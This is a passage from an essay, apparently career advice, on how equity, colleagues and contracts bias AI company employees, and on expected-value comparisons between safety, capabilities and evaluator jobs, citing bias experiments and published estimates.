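The people who know most about employees' influence on their companies also have reasons to see their own choices in a good light. Those who stay may own valuable shares, and Zarkesh writes that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Those who leave have given up money and colleagues, and would like to believe that leaving was necessary. Coxon's public doubts about whether he was right to leave are more informative because they do not help justify his decision.

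The engineer can gather better evidence before accepting the safety job by asking people on the team about a decision that changed because one of them objected. Useful details include what the company gave up and who had the final say. The engineer can also ask about an argument they lost. If nobody can think of a decision that changed, or nobody is willing to discuss a lost argument, the engineer should expect to have little influence there beyond the work itself.

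## How pay, colleagues and contracts affect judgement

An engineer who joins a safety team to prevent a catastrophe may not face the hardest decisions, such as whether to oppose a launch or resign, until much later. By then the engineer may be rich, spend most evenings with colleagues and have signed a promise not to reveal what the company is doing. Effective altruists call a gradual loss of one's original aims *value drift*. Beliefs can also drift, so that someone who cares as much as ever about preventing a catastrophe comes to think, for poor reasons, that the company is already preventing it.

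There is little good evidence on how long people keep altruistic commitments. Surveys and informal counts within effective altruism tend to miss people who leave. They mostly record donations or membership, which an employee could keep up long after their judgement had changed.

### Pay and shares

Unvested equity, meaning shares or options that employees receive only if they stay, makes leaving expensive. Shares that employees already own tie their wealth to the company's success, even after they leave. Both effects can be large, as at Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. At the end of September, holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the other $46 billion depended on people staying.

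Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts the average Anthropic employee's holding at about $44 million at the offer price. Most employees probably have less than that, because early staff own far more than recent recruits. If a pause in development cut the share price by 10%, an employee with the average holding would lose $4.4 million on paper, which is almost ten years' pay at the top of the range OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher in May.

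IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, said very few people leave Anthropic and staff understand what they could give up by going. Another, more innocent explanation for the low turnover is that most staff joined recently. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four fifths of its staff had been there for less than two years.

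Most Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule sales in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These restrictions help prevent insider trading, but they also mean that an employee who finds a dangerous flaw in a model will probably still own many shares while deciding whether to report it.

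80,000 Hours advises employees to keep enough money outside the company to be able to quit. Spending modestly matters as much as saving, because someone who has come to need $400,000 a year will struggle to move to a non-profit evaluator. These habits reduce the fear of being poor after quitting, but they don't remove the temptation to stay and get rich, because an employee who lives on $80,000 a year still gives up millions by leaving before the shares vest.

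Selling shares as early as possible reduces the conflict of interest, but in hindsight it looks like a poor financial decision. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in spring 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion, and by the time of the listing its valuation was about 24 times as high.

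Employees can also pledge shares to charity. Anthropic matches pledges three to one for staff who joined before May 17, 2024, up to half of their vested shares. A pledge removes the personal gain, but the donor may still want the price to rise for the charities' sake. With the match, $1 million in pledged shares becomes $4 million, so a 10% fall in the price costs the charities $400,000. Someone who would be ashamed to put their own wealth before safety might see that loss as a good reason to oppose a pause.

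The most thorough remedy is to refuse equity. Carlsmith considered this but decided to accept his for the time being, mainly so that he could donate, but also for his own security and to help his family. He recognised that choosing safety over profit could cost him money. He also pointed out that if only safety staff were expected to give up their shares, they would earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities work, which might put people off safety jobs. A company could avoid this by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash.

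### Experiments on biased judgement

Experiments on bargaining suggest that people find it difficult to stop their interests from affecting their beliefs. An employee who admits that money makes it hard to leave may therefore be wrong to deny that it also affects their beliefs.

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages about a road accident, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each person guessed how much a judge had awarded and was rewarded for a good guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. In one version, some people learned which side they were on before they read the case and others learned afterwards (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew beforehand settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining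 Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the self-serving bias to selective evaluation of the information.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students in 49 pairs. In the 26 pairs given no special instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants', and nine pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked both students in the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap fell to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

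The size of the original effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in which people learned their side before or after reading. Those who knew their side beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. They did not test the list of weaknesses, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from one small study in this setting.

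Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied a situation closer to an employee's. They asked 139 professional auditors to judge five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

In their next experiment, 56 people advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each adviser then gave a private estimate of the company's value, which the client never saw, and earned a bonus for coming close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client did well or chose to reward them. These differences in pay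 had no significant effect on the private estimates, so working for one side was enough to bias people.

The advisers knew they were biased but underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

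Money may still affect judgement. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the effect of a few dollars is weak evidence about the effect of $44 million. The experiments also lasted hours at most and assigned people to sides at random. Employees choose their company, often because they already agree with it, but they also spend years there, work with people they like and have far more to lose, all of which could make the bias stronger.

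People's roles can bias their judgement quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a study of 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case in class. Within 40 minutes of learning their roles, more than half of the students representing the government predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those representing the defendant. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Spamann points out that such a gap proves that somebody is biased but not who. The same is true when AI company staff disagree about the risk with their critics, who also have loyalties.

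### Colleagues who share an outlook

An Anthropic employee who discussed Carlsmith's decision to accept equity thought their own shares hardly affected their judgement. The employee worried more about the influence of their social environment and of having a secure, high-status job. This fits what Moore and colleagues found about roles and pay, but the advisers in that study estimated their own bias poorly, which is a reason not to rely on the employee's own estimate.

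Colleagues can influence a newcomer without trying to. 80,000 Hours notes that most will be honest about the good they think the company does, but that companies tend to employ people who believe in their decisions. If 20 intelligent colleagues all formed the same view from the same meetings and internal documents, their agreement may be closer to one piece of evidence than 20, but a newcomer may count it as 20.

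Zarkesh recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. He thinks biases are particularly hard to see when the intelligent, well-meaning people around you share them. In the three months after leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and staff at other AI companies, and was surprised by how much his views shifted.

Zarkesh's account doesn't prove that his judgement improved, because the new group he joined may have influenced him too. Leaving may not remove a bias quickly either. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) had people act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and then predict the court's ruling. The bias remained after they gave up the role, even when they could earn a substantial sum for accuracy. Zarkesh's experience suggests that conversations with outsiders helped him more than resigning did, and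 an employee can have those conversations without resigning.

80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and spending time with people who share your values and are trying to form accurate beliefs about the risks. It also warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success. Avoiding this may take some effort for a safety researcher in San Francisco, because many friends in the field will work at a frontier company or hope to.

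Outside friends are less useful if they all agree, and people who expect catastrophe can be as uniform in their views as people at a company. The engineer would do better with one friend who thinks the company is reckless and another who thinks the danger is exaggerated, provided both are willing to say so. Friends also can't correct a belief that rests on confidential facts the engineer isn't free to share.

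### People who think of themselves as altruists

People who took their jobs to protect humanity find it harder to admit that the work does harm than people who took them for the money, because admitting it would change their idea of themselves. Zarkesh had this difficulty. As Anthropic's competitors increasingly came to share its concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work had done harm.

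Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Altruists may be especially susceptible, because they can explain each compromise as a sacrifice for the mission. An employee who keeps quiet about a rushed safety test might say that they are saving their influence for something more important. They may be right, but an employee who gives this reason every time will never use that influence.

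An employee could benefit from a review every six months or so with someone who owns no shares in the company, doesn't want to work there and, ideally, advised against taking the job. The employee should bring a written list of the best reasons to leave, because writing down weaknesses helped in Babcock and colleagues' experiment, while a reminder to be neutral had no effect on Spamann's students. The reviewer can ask how the employee has spent the past six months, when they last objected to something, and whether they would take the same job today without the shares.

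The employee still decides what to tell the reviewer, and may choose a sympathetic reviewer. Writing the list can also become routine, with the same three weaknesses appearing each time and nothing done about them. The reviewer should therefore keep the old lists. If a reason that seemed decisive two years ago has disappeared from the list, the employee should be able to say what changed.

### When insiders are right to change their minds

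Sometimes an employee's views change because they have learned something. Insiders see how safeguards work in practice, which safety tests managers take seriously and which public criticisms rest on a misunderstanding. 80,000 Hours accepts that colleagues may change a person's mind with good arguments. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of views, but he did not want to commit in advance to learning nothing that would bring him closer to Anthropic's outlook, which would also be a bias.

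Working at an AI company doesn't always make people less worried, as Hubinger's and Marks's public warnings show. But people can keep their beliefs about the danger and still judge their own part in it too leniently. An employee who thinks catastrophe is as likely as they did five years ago may now accept work they would once have refused.

It helps to ask what the new evidence is. "I watched the security team find and fix the flaw I was worried about" would also impress someone with no shares. "I have got to know the leadership, and they really care" is a weaker reason, since Zarkesh still believes that Amodei cares and left anyway. The employee could also write down predictions, such as whether the company will delay its next model if a test goes badly. If the company keeps doing better than the employee expected, it is reasonable to trust it more.

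### Contracts and confidentiality

Contracts can damage judgement as well as restrict speech, because an employee who can't discuss a concern in public won't hear outsiders' objections to their reasoning. Some confidentiality is necessary, since nobody should publish a model's weights or instructions for getting around its safeguards, but agreements that forbid criticism are harder to defend.

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. When OpenAI dropped the terms, it said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat could work without being carried out. An engineer who asked former employees about the company while the terms were in force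 might have heard only praise or silence, with no way of knowing why.

Anthropic had used milder agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that it had routinely included promises not to criticise the company in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. The company had begun to remove these terms that June, and it promised not to enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could mention them.

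Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say publicly. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to tell the communications staff informally what he plans to write about AI. An engineer could ask for similar terms by email before accepting an offer, when the company is most willing to agree.

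This arrangement makes it harder for a manager to invent a restriction later. But Carlsmith still needs approval to write about his own work, the subject on which the public has most to learn. The arrangement also can't stop people from censoring themselves. An employee may soften a critical essay just because the communications staff will be told about it in advance. Carlsmith acknowledged that informal pressure, confidential information and being busy could all limit what he wrote. An employee could keep a list of pieces they decided not to publish, with the reason for each, and show it to the outside reviewer.

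### Leaving conditions

Employees can also decide in advance what would make them leave, before they have a fortune to lose. A vague promise to go "if the company becomes irresponsible" is nearly useless, because the person who judges whether it has happened will be the one with the shares. More specific conditions are better, but people can explain those away as well. The engineer might write these three:

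- *I will resign if the company releases a model that its safety policy forbids.*
- *I will leave the team if I spend more than half of my time on capabilities work for six months.*
- *I will resign if managers stop me from warning the government or an outside evaluator about a serious danger.*

A company can get around the condition about releases by changing its policy. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, an employee could have told themselves that the condition no longer applied, or that the new policy was wiser. To prevent this, the engineer could tie the condition to the policy in force when they joined. But the old policy may be a bad one, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's was, so the condition might allow an exception if the outside reviewer agrees that the change makes a catastrophe less likely.

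The condition about capabilities work depends on how projects are labelled, and the argument over human feedback showed that researchers can sincerely describe the same project as safety work or as product development. The engineer may also keep expecting the extra work to end after the next launch. 80,000 Hours advises employees to notice when a company guides them into a different role, and reports that some companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety jobs. A monthly record of projects would let the reviewer, rather than the engineer, classify them, and the six months should count even if the work is about to end.

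The condition about warnings applies only if the employer refuses permission, so an employee can avoid triggering it by never asking. They might decide to gather evidence for another month before asking, or tell themselves that an answer of "not yet" isn't a refusal. The engineer could promise to raise any such danger in writing within a week, and to treat 30 days without an answer as a refusal. Thirty days is too long if the danger is urgent, so the engineer should find out before joining which reports to the authorities the law protects.

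Someone could dismiss all three conditions for leaving by arguing that a careful person is needed more than ever now that the company has become careless. Sometimes this is true. Shlegeris's ten people expect their company to be careless and stay to install safeguards that require little from the company, so a condition about its behaviour would make them leave just when they had planned to be there. Someone with a plan like theirs should set conditions about their own work, such as leaving if the company removes the safeguards or takes away the access needed to install them.

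Anthropic's rules for selling shares follow a similar principle. Employees must commit in advance to a number of shares, a price and a date, so they can't decide in response to the latest news. An employee who sets a condition for leaving isn't bound to it in the same way. The engineer could give the outside reviewer a signed copy of the conditions and agree to resign once one is met, unless the reviewer is persuaded that the engineer should stay.

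## Calculating the expected benefit and harm of a job

The engineer with three offers can estimate how each job would change the chance of a catastrophe. The numbers below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own.

### The training job

Suppose the engineer joins the training team and stays until transformative AI arrives, a little over four years later. An average researcher who does this brings the date forward by about 0.12 days, or three hours. Suppose also that an extra year before that date would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The job then raises that chance by

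0.12 / 365 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000033

or 3.3 in a million.

If replaceability means that the engineer adds only half a researcher to the field, the harm is half as large.

### The safety job

Now suppose that all safety work together lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, and that 1,500 people do it. On average, each removes about 33 in a million. One more person usually adds less than that, because the people already in the field have taken many of the most useful projects. If the engineer is worth 0.3 of the average, the safety job removes

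0.05 / 1,500 × 0.3 = 0.00001

or 10 in a million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, this is equivalent in expectation to saving 80,000 lives.

The benefit is larger than the training job's harm partly because fewer people work on safety. Christiano made a similar argument about his own research in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session. He said that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger part of the work he would regret losing if AI came sooner. A commenter replied that people who are right about AI's future while most of the field is wrong might speed up AI far more than the same number of other researchers would. Anthropic's rise to the frontier since then gives that reply some support.

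The safety job also does some harm. If the engineer contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a colleague on the training team, the job adds 0.3 in a million to the risk, which leaves a net benefit of 9.7 in a million. Other harms are harder to measure. When asked how his research might have made things worse, Christiano suggested that he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people to worry less, or given social cover to irresponsible projects.

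The engineer can at least work out how large such harms would have to be to cancel the 9.7. It would take another eight and a half hours of acceleration, about as much as three average capabilities researchers cause. If the engineer's reputation persuaded three people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI to join the training team, the safety job would do roughly as much harm as good.

### Comparing the three offers

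Suppose that the engineer's work at the evaluator is worth 0.8 times as much as the same work on the safety team, because the evaluator has limited access to models, and that the work doesn't speed up AI at all. The second assumption may be generous, since developers can use a good test to measure their own progress. In the table, a plus sign means a higher chance of catastrophe.

| Change in the chance of catastrophe, in millionths | Training team | Safety team | Evaluator |
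|---|---|---|---|
| From faster AI | +3.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| From safety work | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| Total | +3.3 | −9.7 | −8 |
| Compared with the best other offer | +13 | −1.7 | +1.7 |

The last row should guide the choice. The safety job is worth only 1.7 in a million more than the evaluator's job, so the engineer would lose little by turning it down. The training job is 13 in a million worse than the safety job, mostly because the engineer would give up the safety work.

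Personal fit or replaceability could easily outweigh a difference of 1.7. If the engineer is unusually good at designing tests, and would achieve 1.5 times as much at the evaluator as a typical recruit, the evaluator's offer is worth 12 and becomes the better one. If the safety team has a strong runner-up while the evaluator has nobody else, the engineer might add the equivalent of half a worker at the company and a whole worker at the evaluator. The company's offer would then be worth about 5 and the evaluator's 8.

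The best alternative may also be something other than research. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that nobody knows how effective direct safety work is, and suggests that people early in their careers consider earning money to give away, or "meta" careers that help other people do good. Suppose a non-profit can employ a safety researcher as useful as the engineer for $300,000 a year. Someone on the training team would have to give the non-profit about $100,000 a year to make up for a harm of 3.3 in a million. A tenth of a $445,000 salary would cover less than half of that. A donor in an unrelated industry who gave the same $100,000 would have no harm to make up for.

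### Capabilities work as preparation

Some people take capabilities jobs to build career capital for later safety work. In this example, the job does 3.3 in a million of harm and the later work would do 10 in a million of good. The plan therefore breaks even only if the capabilities job raises the chance of that later work by

3.3 / 10 = 0.33

or about a third. Someone who already had a 20% chance of moving into safety would need the job to raise it to 53%.

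That test compares the training job with a job that has no effect on AI, but the engineer already has an offer from a safety team, which is a much better alternative. Two years on the training team would add about 1.6 in a million to the risk, and two years of safety work afterwards would remove about 5 in a million. Going straight to the safety team would remove about 10 in a million over the same four years. To match that, the training job would have to make the engineer 2.3 times as useful in safety work afterwards, even if the engineer was certain to switch.

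For someone without a safety offer, whether a capabilities job does more good than harm depends heavily on how much a year's delay lowers the risk. Suppose a graduate's only other offer is at a bank, and the graduate could learn enough from two or three years of capabilities work but might stay for all four. The job raises the chance of later safety work by ten percentage points, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in a million. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the job's harm is 3.3 in a million, so the job makes a catastrophe more likely by 2.3 in a million overall. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, the harm falls to 0.33 in a million, and the job makes a catastrophe less likely by about 0.7 in a million.

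If a year's delay is worth 0.1 points, the break-even increase is only about three percentage points. If it is worth six points, as it would be if two years halved a 25% risk, the job's harm is about 20 in a million, and even a guaranteed move into safety would not make up for it. The engineer has less reason to worry about this uncertainty, because the safety job is better than the training job at all three values.

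### Trying a job that one can leave

Nobody can be sure of their personal fit before starting a job, so finding out has some value. Suppose the engineer knows that the evaluator's job would be worth 12 in a million over four years. The safety job would be worth 18 if the engineer suits it and 2 if not, with even odds. Its expected value is therefore 10, so an engineer who had to commit for four years should choose the evaluator's job.

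An engineer who can leave after a year should try the safety team. If it goes well, the engineer stays and removes 18 in a million. If it goes badly, the engineer spends a quarter of the time in the job worth 2 and the rest at the evaluator:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 12 = 9.5

The average of 18 and 9.5 is 13.75, which is better than 12.

The trial works only if the evaluator will still have a job to offer and the engineer notices that things are going badly and leaves. Unvested shares and friendly colleagues make the engineer less likely to do so. With these numbers, the trial is worthwhile only if an engineer who turns out to be badly suited has at least a 53% chance of leaving.

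### Published estimates

Most published attempts at this calculation estimate only the benefit of safety work. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an early online calculator in which users enter the total existential risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's eventual size. Its makers expected the answer to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. As a rough test, they suggested looking elsewhere if a career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, since fewer than 10 billion people share humanity's influence over the future. The engineer's 10 in a million is 100,000 times as high, so the test does not help in choosing between the safety team and the evaluator.

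The doubling method is a useful check on the engineer's estimate. If the risk is 25% and each doubling of the safety community removes a twentieth of it, adding one person to a community of 1,500 reduces the risk by about 12 in a million. This is close to the engineer's estimate of 10 in a million, but the agreement is reassuring only if the guesses behind both figures are reasonable.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a middle case and a deliberately low one. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%, which the calculation treats as five percentage points. This is an expected reduction of 10 in a million per researcher. In the low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, or 0.01 in a million per researcher. Both figures are for the average researcher, so multiplying by the 0.3 used for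 the engineer would reduce them.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a post by a first-year university student choosing a career, uses estimates meant to be cautious. The student put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far would remove 5% of that risk. The student also assumed that a new graduate would do 0.3 of an average researcher's work at first and more later, adding 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, and that nobody else would have done 30% of this work. These inputs imply that the career would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.02 in a million. The student still valued the career at about $5 million a year in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, because the calculation included future generations.

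A month later, the student added a warning to the post, which had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group had pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student, who had used an AI model to help find sources, no longer knew where the lower number came from. Using 25% instead raises the result to about 0.6 in a million.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Reduction per person, in millionths |
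|---|---|---|
| The engineer's safety job | All safety work removes 5 points; 1,500 people; one more is worth 0.3 of the average | 10 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle case | 50% chance of removing 5 points; 2,500 people | 10 |
| The same, low case | 1% chance of removing 1 point; 10,000 people | 0.01 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* | 0.75% risk; 5% of it removed per doubling of research | About 0.02 |
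| The same, corrected | 25% risk | About 0.6 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because people disagree about the size of the risk and how much research reduces it. The lower estimates can't simply replace the benefit in the engineer's calculation, because the benefit and harm must rest on consistent assumptions. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.75% can't also think that a year's delay removes one percentage point. Removing one point from a 25% risk cuts it by 4%. If a year's delay also cuts a 0.75% risk by 4%, the training job's harm falls from 3.3 in a million to 0.1 in a million.

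One commenter on the student's post thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm by making AI easier to sell. A simple adjustment suggested in the discussion was to assume a 90% chance that doubling the number of researchers lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8%. This correction is small beside a factor of 1,000, though it would be larger if the possible harm were greater than the possible benefit. The commenter cared more about whether newcomers could explain how past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

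Christiano thinks that people who make a serious effort to do good should usually worry more about achieving nothing than about doing net harm, except when they try to gain political power or undermine other people's plans. Another commenter on the student's post said that a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is based on a similar assumption. By default in the model, a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

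### Averages that describe few people

Some researchers achieve far more than others. The student's post cites a study of Norwegian universities in which about 20% of tenured staff produced half of all research output, and the more productive half produced almost 85%. Contributions to safety research may be even more unequal, because the study measured how much people produced, and developers may use only a few of safety researchers' ideas.

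The 2,500-researcher estimate drew a question about how much safety research is relevant to catastrophe. The author's reply invited readers to adjust the estimate if they thought that only 200 people were doing anything worthwhile. Each of those 200 would then remove 125 in a million, and the other 2,300 would remove nothing. The average is still 10, but a researcher chosen at random has a 92% chance of removing nothing.

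An engineer who knew nothing about their own ability could use the average, but most people have some evidence, such as their earlier research or a supervisor's opinion. If that evidence suggests the engineer has a 20% chance of being among the 200, the expected benefit is 25 in a million. If the chance is 2%, the expected benefit is 2.5 in a million, and a job in operations or policy might be better.

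Exceptional ability also makes the training job more harmful. A capabilities researcher who does 20 times as much as the average would raise the risk by about 66 in a million. The people who could do the most good on a safety team may therefore also do the most harm on the training team.

### Why the best-looking offer tends to disappoint

Even if the engineer is equally likely to overestimate and underestimate each job, the job that ranks highest will probably be worth less than it seems. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that an option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the estimate is too high, so choosing the highest tends to select overestimates.

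Suppose three jobs would each remove exactly 8 in a million, but the engineer's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 12. All three estimates will be too low only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, at least one job looks as if it is worth 12, and the engineer chooses it. The average estimate for the chosen job is

7/8 × 12 + 1/8 × 4 = 11

which is 3 more than it is worth. With ten such jobs, the engineer would almost always expect 12.

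*Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than they expected. This disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures but said this pattern still held.

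Their remedy, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards what such options are usually worth, and to pull the least reliable ones furthest. Suppose jobs like these usually remove about 5 in a million, with a standard deviation of 3. The engineer puts the evaluator's job at 12, but knows little about it, so the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 6. The corrected estimate is

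5 + (12 − 5) × 3² / (3² + 6²) = 6.4

The engineer has talked to several people on the safety team, so the error in the 9.7 has a standard deviation of only 3:

5 + (9.7 − 5) × 3² / (3² + 3²) = 7.35

The safety job now has the higher estimate, although its original estimate was lower. If both estimates were equally unreliable, the correction would reduce them without changing their order.

The difficulty is knowing what such jobs are usually worth. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's correction and one the statistician proposed in an article a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. That method can estimate the typical value and the spread from the options themselves, which works well for a firm with records of hundreds of past projects. The engineer has only three offers, and nobody has measured how much a job reduced the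 chance of a catastrophe, so both the 5 and the 3 are guesses. The correction still gives the engineer a reason to spend a week learning more about the evaluator before turning down its offer.

### When one optimist is enough

A related error can occur when several people consider the same action. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want to serve the common good and can each launch a project that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will launch it more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

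The curse is strongest when one person or group can cause the whole effect. Suppose five groups consider founding a frontier AI company that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

although each group is right 80% of the time. The four groups that decide against it can't prevent the harm.

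Taking an ordinary job at an existing company is different because the company needs many workers, and each brings transformative AI forward by hours at most. If 20 of 100 qualified people wrongly think the work is harmless, the company gains up to 20 workers. The harm grows with the number of people who make this mistake, and each of them causes only a small part of it.

A single vacancy can look more like the founding case because one willing candidate is enough to fill it, but the engineer's choice makes less difference if another candidate would accept anyway. The engineer can still learn from the people who turned the job down. If three equally well-informed friends refused it because they thought it harmful, the engineer should ask what they know before assuming they were too cautious.

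Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone when others who could have acted chose not to. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support this principle, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Coxon's resignation, which made his colleagues' private fears public, is a possible counterexample to the principle.

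*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect everyone who can act alone, and that people who know how easily they could be wrong can allow for it. For example, the five groups could each demand stronger evidence before founding a company. If that cut each group's chance of a mistake from 20% to 5%, the chance of at least one harmful launch would fall from 67% to 23%. Demanding stronger evidence would also stop some good projects.

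An employee in an ordinary job may occasionally face a decision more like a founder's. For example, a capabilities researcher can reveal a brilliant idea without anyone else's agreement, and nobody can take it back. If several colleagues have had the same idea and kept quiet, the one who reveals it will probably be the least worried. Before telling a manager, the researcher should discuss the idea with someone trustworthy who is more worried, as far as confidentiality allows.

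## Risk aversion, small probabilities and deep uncertainty

The engineer ranked the jobs by expected value, although even the best job would probably change nothing and might do harm. People often turn down such bets in their own lives. Most would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million, even though the chance is worth $20 million in expectation, because the first $10 million changes a person's life far more than the next $10 million.

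In 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, Todd argues that altruists have much less reason to be risk-averse, because saving a second life does as much good as saving the first. He would prefer a 10% chance of saving 200 people to a 90% chance of saving ten, since the first saves 20 people in expectation and the second saves nine.

One career is also a small part of everything people do for the world, so its risks largely average out. If 1,000 people each take a job with an independent 10% chance of success, each will probably fail, but between 70 and 130 of them will almost certainly succeed. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

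Todd qualifies his advice with the rule "limit downsides, then target upsides". He suggests listing possible careers, removing or changing any that could seriously harm the world or oneself, and then seriously considering whichever would achieve the most if it went very well. He also warns about overconfidence. More than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but about 2% did. If the altruist with a 10% chance of saving 200 people really has a 2% chance, the expected number saved falls from 20 to four, and the safer option is better.

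The condition is hard to apply to AI companies. A safety job that might raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive by one in a million could cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. Ruling out every job with a possible harm of that size would leave few jobs in AI, perhaps not even one at an evaluator. But someone who ignores such harms because they are improbable can't consistently count improbable benefits of the same size, so the engineer has to weigh the harm against the benefit for these jobs.

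### When the bets don't average out

Risks average out only if they are fairly independent. Suppose ten teams each develop a safeguard with a 10% chance of working, and one working safeguard is enough. If their chances are independent, at least one team succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten safeguards depend on the same assumption, such as that models will write out their reasoning honestly, the probability could be as low as 10%. An engineer who only wants to maximise expected value therefore has a reason to join a team whose approach differs from everyone else's.

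People who join a careful company's training team also share the assumption that its success is good for the world. If that assumption is wrong, they are all making the same mistake, and the effects add up.

Averaging over many bets also fails when one loss rules out further bets. A donor whose charity fails can give to another next year, but nobody can try again after extinction. This matters most to people who can put everything at stake at once, such as company leaders deciding whether to launch a superintelligence. It matters less to an ordinary employee, who changes the odds of extinction by millionths.

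### Sam Bankman-Fried's bets

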